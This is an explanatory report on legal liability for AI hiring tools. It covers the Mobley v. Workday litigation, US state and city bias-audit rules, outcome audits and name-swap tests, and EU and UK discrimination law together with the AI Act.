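Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He filed a complaint with the EEOC in June 2021, and the agency dismissed it in November 2022. He sued Workday on 21 February 2023 (Mealey's, *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*, 2025). The court dismissed his first complaint in that suit on 19 January 2024 but let him amend it (Law and the Workplace, 2024).

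In the amended complaint, Mobley says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 with employers that use Workday's platform and was rejected every time. Judge Rita Lin describes some of these applications in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). One was for a job at Hewlett Packard that he says required the same qualifications as the contract work he was already doing there. He submitted another to Unum at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m., which suggests that software made the decision.

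Lin considered the number and timing of Mobley's rejections enough for a disparate impact claim to go ahead, but at that stage she had to assume that his factual allegations were true. At trial, a run of rejections would be weak evidence by itself, because most applications fail. The plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. If every application had that chance, only about one person in 2,700 would get no offer from 100 applications. But someone with a 2% chance each time would have about a 13% chance of getting no offer (0.98¹⁰⁰). The rejections alone cannot show whether Mobley's chances were low because of his race, his age or the jobs he chose.

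### When a supplier counts as an employer

Workday argued that the discrimination statutes do not cover a software vendor. But Title VII and the federal laws on age and disability discrimination define "employer" to include an employer's agents. On 12 July 2024, Lin held that a company can be liable as an agent if employers delegate to it a function they traditionally perform, such as rejecting applicants, whether it uses people or software to do so.

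Many software companies would still not qualify as agents. Lin gave the example of an employer that uses a spreadsheet to sort workers by birth date and filter out everyone over 40. The maker of the spreadsheet program is not an agent, because the program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Mobley alleged that Workday's tools participate in that decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

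Lin rejected his other argument, that Workday is an employment agency. Such agencies find candidates for employers, whereas Mobley had found the vacancies himself.

The ruling does not settle how courts should treat the developer of a general-purpose language model. A company that sells a finished screening tool built on such a model looks much like Workday. If an employer writes its own prompt and sends applications straight to the model, the developer can argue that it resembles the spreadsheet company. An applicant could answer that a spreadsheet only applies the employer's rule, while the model produces its own assessment of each candidate. Other courts do not have to follow Lin's decision, and Workday can still dispute the facts underlying it.

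### The claim of intentional discrimination

Lin dismissed the disparate treatment claims because nothing in the complaint suggested that Workday intended its tools to discriminate. Mobley argued that the company knew the tools had discriminatory effects, but Lin wrote that under Ninth Circuit precedent, knowing that a policy harms a group is not enough to show intent. Mobley may ask to restore the claims if he obtains evidence of intent.

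As Lin summarised it, the complaint included no test in which changing only a sign of race changed an application's result. Her decision therefore leaves open whether a court would infer intent if a supplier had measured that its tool treated applicants differently by name and had not corrected it.

At the hearing, Lin asked Workday about a supplier that knowingly sells employers a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, but doesn't tell them it does so. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know this to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin reasoned that nobody would be liable unless the supplier were liable as an agent. Her solution works when the supplier knows what its tool does, but the supplier of a language model that reacts to names may not know either, so the problem of intent remains.

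Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse, a historically Black college, and Lin accepted that software could plausibly infer his race from that. That alone does not show which group the software would favour, since the open-weight models Karvonen and Marks tested favoured applicants from such colleges.

### The age collective

On 16 May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which people must opt in to join. She explained in her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) that the standard at this stage is low and that the only immediate consequence is a notice inviting people to join. More than 15,000 people have joined.

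The order describes Candidate Skills Match, a feature that extracts skills from a job posting and an application, then labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday said that it does not recommend or screen out anyone. Lin was not persuaded, partly because the company's own website advertised "job recommendations" driven by AI. She added that the software may play a part in the decision even if it cannot reject people by itself.

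Workday also argued that the applicants differed too much in their qualifications, the number of jobs they sought and how often employers rejected them. Lin replied that they shared one central question, whether the recommendation system disadvantages people over 40. She allowed Workday to challenge the collective again once both sides had gathered evidence.

### Access to evidence and the California claims

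The plaintiffs' motion to represent wider classes was due on 16 January 2026. A week earlier, they asked for six more months and blamed Workday for late or incomplete documents (*Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

On 29 May, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler decided that Workday could keep its bias tests confidential. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Workday's lawyers had selected the data and that the tests were meant to support legal advice. Workday did not waive this protection by advertising that it tests for bias. Beeler also declined to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no legal right to demand the data from them. Some customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for it.

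The plaintiffs obtained Workday's reports to the government about its own workforce because the company uses the same tools to hire. They had also asked for applicants' names, but Beeler found that request moot after the plaintiffs admitted in subpoenas to other companies that they did not need the names.

In November 2025, Mobley asked to add three plaintiffs, sex discrimination claims, and claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. On 6 March 2026, the court confirmed that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age law. It sent back the California claims because the complaint did not connect them to the state, according to Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* reports that in July the court refused Workday permission to appeal the age question immediately.

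The California claims survived a second challenge on 22 June. The plaintiffs now alleged that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters, which HR Dive reports the company did not dispute. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the ruling lets applicants who live elsewhere rely on California law if the conduct took place in California. It also makes Workday answerable for its own part in screening, so a plaintiff need not first prove a case against a particular employer. Lin dismissed one plaintiff's new claim that the tools disadvantage Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it.

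### Workday's objections to a class action

The plaintiffs moved for class certification on 14 September 2026. They allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces and that it may therefore reproduce their biases, according to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (Columbus' BIN 1230, 2026), which relays a Reuters report. Workday disputes this.

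On 10 November, Workday opposed the motion and asked Lin to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. The challenged features are Candidate Skills Match, a similar tool called Spotlight, and Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters to reconsider. Two companies built them and trained them on different data, and each customer decides whether to switch them on. Evidence about Spotlight might therefore have little bearing on an applicant scored only by Candidate Skills Match.

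Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored, sorted or screened the overwhelming majority of the people in the age collective. Those people's declarations describe the same rejections and lack of response from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature as from the nearly 500 that had not. This is a good argument against blaming the AI merely because an employer rejected an applicant. It is weaker evidence that the tools treat groups equally, because the two sets of employers may differ in other ways and the declarations do not compare older applicants with younger ones.

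The company also maintains that recruiters make the decisions, so the court would have to examine job by job whether an employer had delegated anything. Workday told Fortune (2025) that its tools consider only listed qualifications and "are not trained to use—or even identify—protected characteristics". Even if that is true, the tools could still be biased, because a tool that learns to value certain colleges or career paths may disadvantage a group without identifying it.

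The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs had obtained did not include it, and gave no opinion on whether the software caused any disparity. Those are serious gaps in a case about the software's effects on older applicants. They also reflect the plaintiffs' limited access to evidence, since Workday's customers hold the application records and the plaintiffs cannot see Workday's bias tests.

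Neither Bot Mutiny nor Maatman and colleagues mention either side's experts running a name-swap test (a matched-pair test that changes only the name). Workday's confidential tests could include one, but nothing public describes their method. The surviving federal claims do not require one, because disparate impact concerns unequal results among real applicants. A name-swap test of Candidate Skills Match might also find no effect, because the name may never reach the comparison if the feature compares only the skills it extracts.

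Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. Her decision will determine whether people can sue as a group, not whether Workday's tools discriminate.

### What states and cities require

State and city rules could require employers to look for bias before anyone sues. Most do not prescribe a test, and none of the four below requires employers to test for bias by changing applicants' names.

| Rule | Main requirements | Must employers compare outcomes by group? | Must they test with changed names? |
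|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Yearly independent audit, published summary, notice to candidates | Yes | No |
| California, civil rights regulations of 2025 | No discriminatory automated systems, records kept for four years | No, but testing counts as evidence | No, but testing counts as evidence |
| Illinois, law in force since January 2026 | No AI with a discriminatory effect, notice that the employer uses AI | No | No |
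| Colorado, replacement law due in January 2027 | Notice, explanation of unfavourable decisions, human review | No | No |

New York City has enforced its law since July 2023. It covers software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates and "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. The city's rules narrow this to cases where the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule a person. An employer that treats a model's score as one consideration among several can conclude that it needs no audit. The duties fall on employers and employment agencies, although suppliers often arrange the audits.

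For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. For a tool that produces scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample instead of the selection rate. The audit covers sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and continue to use the tool.

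Using the median as the cutoff can hide a disparity that appears when an employer is more selective. Suppose two groups of equal size have scores that follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 10, with an average of 70 in the first group and 68 in the second. The overall median is 69. About 54% of the first group and 46% of the second score above it, a ratio of 0.85. If the employer interviews only people who score above 82, about 11.5% of the first group and 8.1% of the second qualify, and the ratio falls to 0.70.

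The audit also leaves out religion, and its ethnic categories come from a federal form that has traditionally counted people of Middle Eastern and North African origin as White. A model that marked down an applicant called Khaled could therefore pass the audit with no sign of a problem.

Enforcement has been weak. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, puts the maximum penalty at $1,500 per violation per day and cites a critical December 2025 audit by the state comptroller. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases of non-compliance among 32 companies that the city had already checked, where the city had found only one.

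California's regulations took effect on 1 October 2025. They apply the state's existing discrimination law to automated decision systems and define an employer's agents to include companies that screen applicants on its behalf, even if software does the screening. Employers don't have to test for bias, but a court may consider whether an employer did, how recent and thorough the testing was, and how the employer responded to the results. Either an outcome comparison or a name-swap test could count as testing.

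This gives California employers a reason to test, but a company that keeps its results confidential, as Workday did, will find it hard to cite them as proof of its care. The four-year record-keeping requirement covers both an automated system's input data and its results, which could help an applicant's expert rerun an old decision.

An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars employers from using AI in recruitment, hiring or promotion if the AI has the effect of subjecting people to discrimination on a protected ground, and from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group. The reference to effects could matter a great deal for discrimination based on names, because an applicant might not have to argue about whether software can intend anything. Employers must tell people that they use AI for these decisions, but the law doesn't require them to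 measure its effects.

Colorado's original 2024 law would have gone further, requiring developers and employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and employers to assess their systems every year. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, then replaced it with a narrower law. The new law focuses on telling people about automated decisions and letting them challenge the results, and developers must provide documentation to help employers comply. It does not appear to require employers to run either kind of test.

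Since 1 October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim, Mills reports. An applicant would still have to show that discrimination occurred.

### Outcome audits and name-swap tests

An audit like New York City's compares the results of real applicants, so it can detect a disparity from any cause, including colleges, gaps in employment and the recruiter's own choices, but it cannot separate these causes. For example, a tool that ranks applicants higher if they live near the workplace might reject more Black applicants in a segregated city. An outcome audit could detect that disparity, but a name-swap test would miss it because the address stays the same under both names.

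A model can also treat applicants differently by name when both groups pass at the same rate. Suppose that on qualifications alone, 55% of an employer's Black applicants and 50% of its White applicants would pass, but the model rejects 5 in every 100 Black applicants who would otherwise have passed because their names are Black-coded. Both groups then pass at a rate of 50%, a ratio of 1.00. Only a name-swap test would find the Black applicants who lost an interview because of their names.

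The result of an outcome audit depends on how the auditor groups the data, because pooling results across many positions can conceal disparities in individual ones. Bommasani and colleagues (2026) examined this in a Stanford-led study of 4 million job applications. They studied scores from job assessments rather than names or language models, so their work is relevant to audit methods but doesn't show whether names affect models' decisions.

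A simple invented case shows how this happens:

| Position | White applicants who pass | Black applicants who pass | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse assistant | 400 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 | 0.67 |
| Sales analyst | 600 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 | 0.67 |
| Both together | 1,000 of 2,000 | 1,000 of 2,000 | 1.00 |

The analyst and warehouse jobs both fall below the four-fifths threshold, the first against Black applicants and the second in their favour, yet the combined selection rates are equal. Favourable treatment at the warehouse does not help a Black applicant for the analyst job.

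New York City's rules do not require separate results for each position. They also let an employer use an audit that combines data from several employers, if that employer contributed data or has never used the tool. Such an audit could reassure a company whose own results are poor.

Pooling affects the Workday case as well. Lin wrote in 2025 that the central question was common to the collective even if the extent of any discrimination varied between employers. Workday argues that customers configure the features differently. This is a stronger objection to a single figure for everyone, since an average across hundreds of employers may not describe any of them. Separate results for each feature and position would answer both concerns, but many positions attract too few applicants for a reliable comparison.

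Averaging name-swap results across jobs can also hide opposite effects, but small applicant pools are less of an obstacle. An auditor can run thousands of matched pairs for a job that only 50 people applied for. The auditor also does not need to know any real applicant's race, which many applicants decline to state and New York City does not let auditors infer. An employer could run both tests on the same tool, using the outcome audit to find positions with unequal results and the name-swap test to check whether names contribute to them.

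## Direct discrimination and the AI Act in the European Union and United Kingdom

An employer's intent to discriminate matters less in European courts than in US courts. Suppose a company's language model gives a résumé 66 points under the name Khaled Mansour and 70 under the name Daniel Peeters, and the company interviews everyone who scores at least 70. If Mansour can show that this is direct discrimination, the company generally cannot justify it by business need.

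### Why the line between direct and indirect matters

The European Union's Race Equality Directive (2000/43) covers direct and indirect discrimination based on racial or ethnic origin. Direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation "on grounds of" racial or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination means applying an apparently neutral rule that puts people of one origin at a particular disadvantage. An organisation can justify such a rule if the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

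The European Union's *Council Directive 2000/78/EC* (2000), usually called the Employment Equality Directive, makes the same distinction for religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 covers all of these grounds and defines direct discrimination as less favourable treatment "because of" a protected characteristic. Northern Ireland has separate legislation.

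A requirement for fluent Dutch may disadvantage applicants of Moroccan origin. A broadcaster could probably justify it for a newsreader, but a warehouse might not be able to justify it for a packer. A company that rejects Moroccans because its customers dislike them cannot justify doing so. In *Feryn* (2008), the director of a Belgian firm that fitted garage doors said publicly that he could not employ "immigrants" because customers would not let them into their homes. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that such a statement was direct discrimination, even though no rejected applicant had come forward. The main exception to the ban on direct discrimination is for jobs that genuinely require a particular characteristic, such as some acting roles.

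A company could hardly justify taking four points off for an Arabic name under either test. But if the discrimination were indirect, the company could defend its use of the model as a whole, for example by arguing that it had thousands of applications to sort, that the model was more consistent than its recruiters, and that no available alternative had a smaller name effect. A lender could add that the model predicted defaults accurately. None of these arguments would be a defence to direct discrimination.

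### Does the name signal ethnicity or religion?

An Arabic name may suggest an ethnic origin, a religion or both. The distinction makes little difference to whether Khaled can sue over a job, because both directives cover work. It matters much more if he applies for a loan, because only the Race Equality Directive also covers goods and services, housing, education, healthcare and social security.

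| What the model reacts to | Jobs, EU directives | Loans and benefits, EU directives | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnic origin | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Religion | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Nationality | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

National laws in the EU can give more protection than the directives require, and other EU rules protect citizens of one member state who work in another.

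A matched-pair test can help separate the first two rows if it includes Arab Christian names, such as Charbel. If Charbel also scores 66, the model is probably reacting to Arab origin. If he scores 70, religion is the more likely explanation.

The Court of Justice has described ethnicity in terms of groups that share a nationality, religion, language, culture and traditions. An Arabic name suggests several of these, but a lender accused of discriminating by name could cite *Jyske Finans* (2017) in its defence. In that case, a Danish finance company had asked Ismar Huskic, a Danish citizen born in Bosnia and Herzegovina, for extra identification because of his birthplace. The Court held that a person's country of birth does not by itself establish their ethnic origin, and that the company's rule did not put any particular ethnic group at a disadvantage, since it applied to people born in many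 countries.

This could be a problem for an applicant whose evidence resembles the results of Lippens's Belgian test, where most of the penalty for Arab names may have applied to any foreign-sounding name. Khaled would have a stronger case if the model treated Arab names clearly worse than other foreign names.

In the *JFS* case (2009), a Jewish school in London gave priority to children whom the Chief Rabbi recognised as Jewish. This recognition normally depended on the mother's descent or conversion. The school's reasons were religious, but a majority of the UK Supreme Court found direct race discrimination because the test depended on ethnic descent.

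### The case that an algorithm can discriminate directly

Lawyers have usually treated biased algorithms as a problem of indirect discrimination. Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth (2022) argue in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* that this approach is too narrow and that some common forms of algorithmic bias may be direct discrimination.

One argument for treating algorithmic bias as direct discrimination concerns criteria that are inseparable from a protected characteristic. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people of state pension age swim free. The pension age was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so Mr James had to pay and his wife did not, though both were 61. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, found direct sex discrimination even though the council only wanted to help pensioners. An algorithm that marks down candidates for attending a women's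 college may likewise be using a criterion inseparable from sex.

The other part concerns the decision-maker's reasoning. British courts accept that prejudice can be unconscious, as the House of Lords held in *Nagarajan v London Regional Transport* (1999). If recruiters rejected people because of race and a developer trained a model on their decisions, the model might also reject people on that ground.

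Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, developed the argument about inseparable criteria into a two-step test. A claimant would have to show that some feature could stand in for the protected characteristic and that the algorithm used it that way. An expert could address the first step by asking the model what it infers from a name, and the second by running a matched-pair test. Editing the model's internals, as Karvonen and Marks tried, would provide more direct evidence, because if removing the race direction shrinks the gap, the model was probably using race.

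### Objections to the argument

An employer could object that names are imperfect proxies for ethnicity. At 61, whether someone had reached pension age depended entirely on their sex, but some Arabs have French first names, and many people with Arabic names are Pakistani or Indonesian. If the law required a perfect match, few names would qualify.

That objection is stronger when a decision follows a fixed rule than when it rests on an inference. A recruiter who sees the name Khaled, assumes that the applicant is Arab and rejects him for that reason has discriminated directly, even if the assumption is unreliable. If a model acts on a similar inference, the applicant can argue that the ground for the decision was the inferred origin, not the spelling of the name, although it is difficult to prove what the model inferred.

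A deeper objection is that a model has no reasons. Campbell and Smith (2022), in *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, propose that direct discrimination occurs when someone treats a person badly and regards that person's protected characteristic as a factor in favour of doing so. On this account, Khaled would have to argue that a language model can regard something as a reason, or find a person at the company who regarded his protected characteristic as one. But the proposal is an alternative to the usual way of distinguishing direct from indirect discrimination, and it is hard to reconcile with *James*, where the council did not regard being male as a reason to charge anyone.

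British law also creates a problem for claimants when a person makes the final decision. In *CLFIS v Reynolds* (2015), the Court of Appeal held that a manager who innocently relies on a colleague's biased report does not discriminate directly. The claimant has to challenge the colleague's report as a separate act. When the biased report comes from a model, there is no colleague to hold responsible. Khaled would need to persuade a tribunal that scoring his application was an act of the employer. That argument seems reasonable when the employer chose the model, wrote the prompt and set the threshold, but the court in *Reynolds* did not decide this point.

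A pure name effect is a narrow case, though some lawyers may also worry that the argument would make nearly every biased algorithm directly discriminatory and leave little role for justification. A model that favours applicants with uninterrupted employment may disadvantage some groups, but employment history can be relevant to a job, whereas being named Khaled has no bearing on whether an applicant can do it.

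### CHEZ and the question of motive

The most useful EU precedent concerns electricity meters in the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa. The supplier, CHEZ, put meters about 6 metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district, compared with 1.7 metres elsewhere. Law & Religion UK's *Discrimination, equal treatment, electricity and collateral damage* (2015) explains that the company was responding to tampering and illegal connections. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a grocery shop in the district, complained that she could not read her meter.

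Nikolova was not Roma, and her opponents used this against her (Cox, 2015). In *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected their argument, holding that a person who suffers the same disadvantage as an ethnic group because of a measure aimed at that group can also bring a claim. By the same reasoning, a Pakistani applicant whom a model penalised as an Arab should not lose merely because the model misidentified their ethnicity. Someone whose loan a model delayed because of a relative's name might also have a claim.

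The Court held that treatment is direct discrimination if ethnic origin determined the decision to impose it, even if the company was not hostile to Roma people. But the Court also described direct discrimination as covering measures introduced for reasons related to ethnic origin. It pointed to evidence of the company's thinking, including statements that Roma people were responsible for most of the illegal connections. These could suggest that the company had acted on an ethnic stereotype, even if it also had other reasons.

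Khaled would rely on the first formulation because his name determined the result, and the employer would rely on the second because nobody introduced the model for an ethnic reason. *CHEZ* does not settle the issue, since it concerned a deliberate policy by people who knew which district they were dealing with. McCrudden's *The New Architecture of EU Equality Law after CHEZ* examines whether the judgment changed the boundary between direct and indirect discrimination.

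The Court left the final classification to the Bulgarian court, but said the measure seemed disproportionate even if it was only indirectly discriminatory. Everyone in the district had to live with inaccessible meters because some people had tampered with meters. A lender that demanded extra documents from everyone with an Arabic name because some transfers come from abroad would face much the same criticism.

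### Shifting the burden of proof

Under both directives, a claimant such as Khaled only has to establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The employer must then prove that it did not discriminate. The Equality Act has a similar rule.

A series of rejections is usually not enough to support an inference of discrimination. In *Royal Mail v Efobi* (2021), a Nigerian-born postman with computing qualifications had applied unsuccessfully for more than 30 other jobs at the company. The UK Supreme Court confirmed that he first had to prove facts from which a tribunal could infer discrimination. The company's failure to call the recruiters as witnesses did not make up for the lack of such facts.

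A name-swap test could. Suppose an expert runs 200 applications through the employer's own system, each under an Arab and a Dutch name. The system accepts only the Dutch name in 24 pairs and only the Arab name in 6. The gap is (24 − 6) / 200 = 9 percentage points, and McNemar's test gives:

(|24 − 6| − 1)² / (24 + 6) = 289 / 30 ≈ 9.6

That is well above 3.84, the usual threshold for statistical significance. If Khaled's own résumé also passed much more often under Dutch names, a court would have good grounds to presume discrimination. A published test of the same model would carry much less weight, because the effect can change with the prompt, the job and the cut-off.

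The employer could still win, for example by showing that Khaled's application would have failed under either name. A Dutch case illustrates the two stages. Robin Pocornie, a Black student in Amsterdam, complained that exam software had trouble detecting her face. In 2022 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found enough evidence to presume discrimination and asked her university to disprove it. The university later produced data on the software's performance, and in 2023 the institute accepted that it had not discriminated against her through the software.

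Applicants rarely have access to the system. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right to see the file of the person who got the job, but that an employer's refusal to disclose anything can count towards a presumption of discrimination. Cloisters, a barristers' chambers, suggests in *Algorithms, apps & artificial intelligence 2* that an algorithm's opacity could itself become central to a case, citing *Danfoss* (1989). In that case, women earned less on average under an opaque pay system, and the Court required the employer to prove that the system did not discriminate.

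Data protection law may also help. Kelly-Lyth points to the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a woman was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company had used her data, and suggested that this might include how far different data would have changed the result. An applicant could reasonably ask what would have happened under a different name. The right generally covers decisions made without meaningful human involvement, but it can also cover an automated score if the person making the decision relies on it heavily.

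Equality bodies have also begun to apply discrimination law to automated selection. In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta discriminated by sex in how it showed job advertisements to Facebook users. France's Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion later that year and classified the practice as indirect discrimination. These findings concern who sees a vacancy, not how a model scores applicants' names. They still show that an equality body can act on evidence from outside tests without proof that anyone at the company intended the result.

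The UK Labour Law Blog (2020) argued that existing British law could cover much discrimination by algorithms, although claimants would often struggle to prove it. In one prominent case, Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier, sued Uber Eats after its facial recognition checks led to his removal from the app. The company settled in 2024, so the claim ended without a ruling.

### What the AI Act asks for

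Discrimination law mostly works after someone has suffered harm. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to look for risks before selling or using certain systems. It classes a system as high-risk if its purpose falls within a list of sensitive uses. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* reproduces the list, which includes:

- filtering job applications and evaluating candidates;
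- assessing people's creditworthiness, except to detect fraud;
- deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits;
- prioritising emergency patients.

A system can be high-risk even if recruiters are free to overrule it. The European Commission gives the example of a tool that ranks candidates, which is high-risk because the ranking is a main input to the recruiter's decision. A tool that only schedules interviews, or sorts the contents of CVs into a searchable database, is exempt. A model that writes an assessment of each applicant's suitability, like the summaries in Nghiem and colleagues' experiment, would probably not be exempt, because its wording can influence who gets an interview.

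Most duties fall on the provider, meaning the company that develops the system or puts its name on it. Providers must manage risks, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. Article 10 of the AI Act also requires them to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases.

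Article 10 does not prescribe a name-swap test. A provider could check that its data represent different groups and still miss a gap that appears only when a customer adds a company profile to the prompt. Matched pairs would be a sensible part of the testing data because they measure the behaviour the provider needs to prevent.

An employer that builds its own screening tool on a general-purpose model is likely to count as the provider, even though it has never seen the model's training data. If someone else turns a company's system into a high-risk one, the amended act requires the company to supply documentation and disclose known limitations, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may use its system in that way.

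*Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* also requires public authorities and lenders that assess creditworthiness to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they use a high-risk system, but it does not require this of most private employers.

### Using sensitive data to look for bias

An auditor comparing results for real applicants by ethnicity or religion needs data that EU privacy law normally forbids organisations to process. The AI Act originally made a narrow exception for providers of high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended the exception to organisations that use those systems and to providers and users of other AI systems.

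The exception applies only when it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. The organisation must restrict access, keep the data from other parties, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

A name-swap test can avoid most of these restrictions by using invented people. An employer might still need the exception to find out whether real Muslim applicants do worse for other reasons, such as gaps in employment. The new permission does not require employers to investigate.

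### The delay to December 2027

The duties for these high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission planned to postpone them, and an amending regulation published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027.

The main reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, confirms the new date. It reports that only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then.

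If a provider puts a screening tool on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules apply to it only if its design changes significantly after that date. The provider can keep selling the same version to other customers. Replacing the underlying language model might count as a significant change, but the regulation is not explicit about this. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

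The permission to use sensitive data already applies, so companies can begin checking for bias before they have to. Equality bodies can also ask AI regulators for documents that companies keep under the act, though there may be few to obtain until the duties begin. The delay does not affect the two equality directives, so an applicant whom a model rejects because of an Arabic name can sue now.

The AI Act does not cover a British employer using a model to fill jobs in Britain, though a British supplier must comply if it sells its tool in the EU. British public bodies have a separate duty to consider equality in their work. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by using facial recognition without taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. A British council that used a language model to assess benefit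 claims would risk the same finding if it never checked how the model responded to claimants' names.
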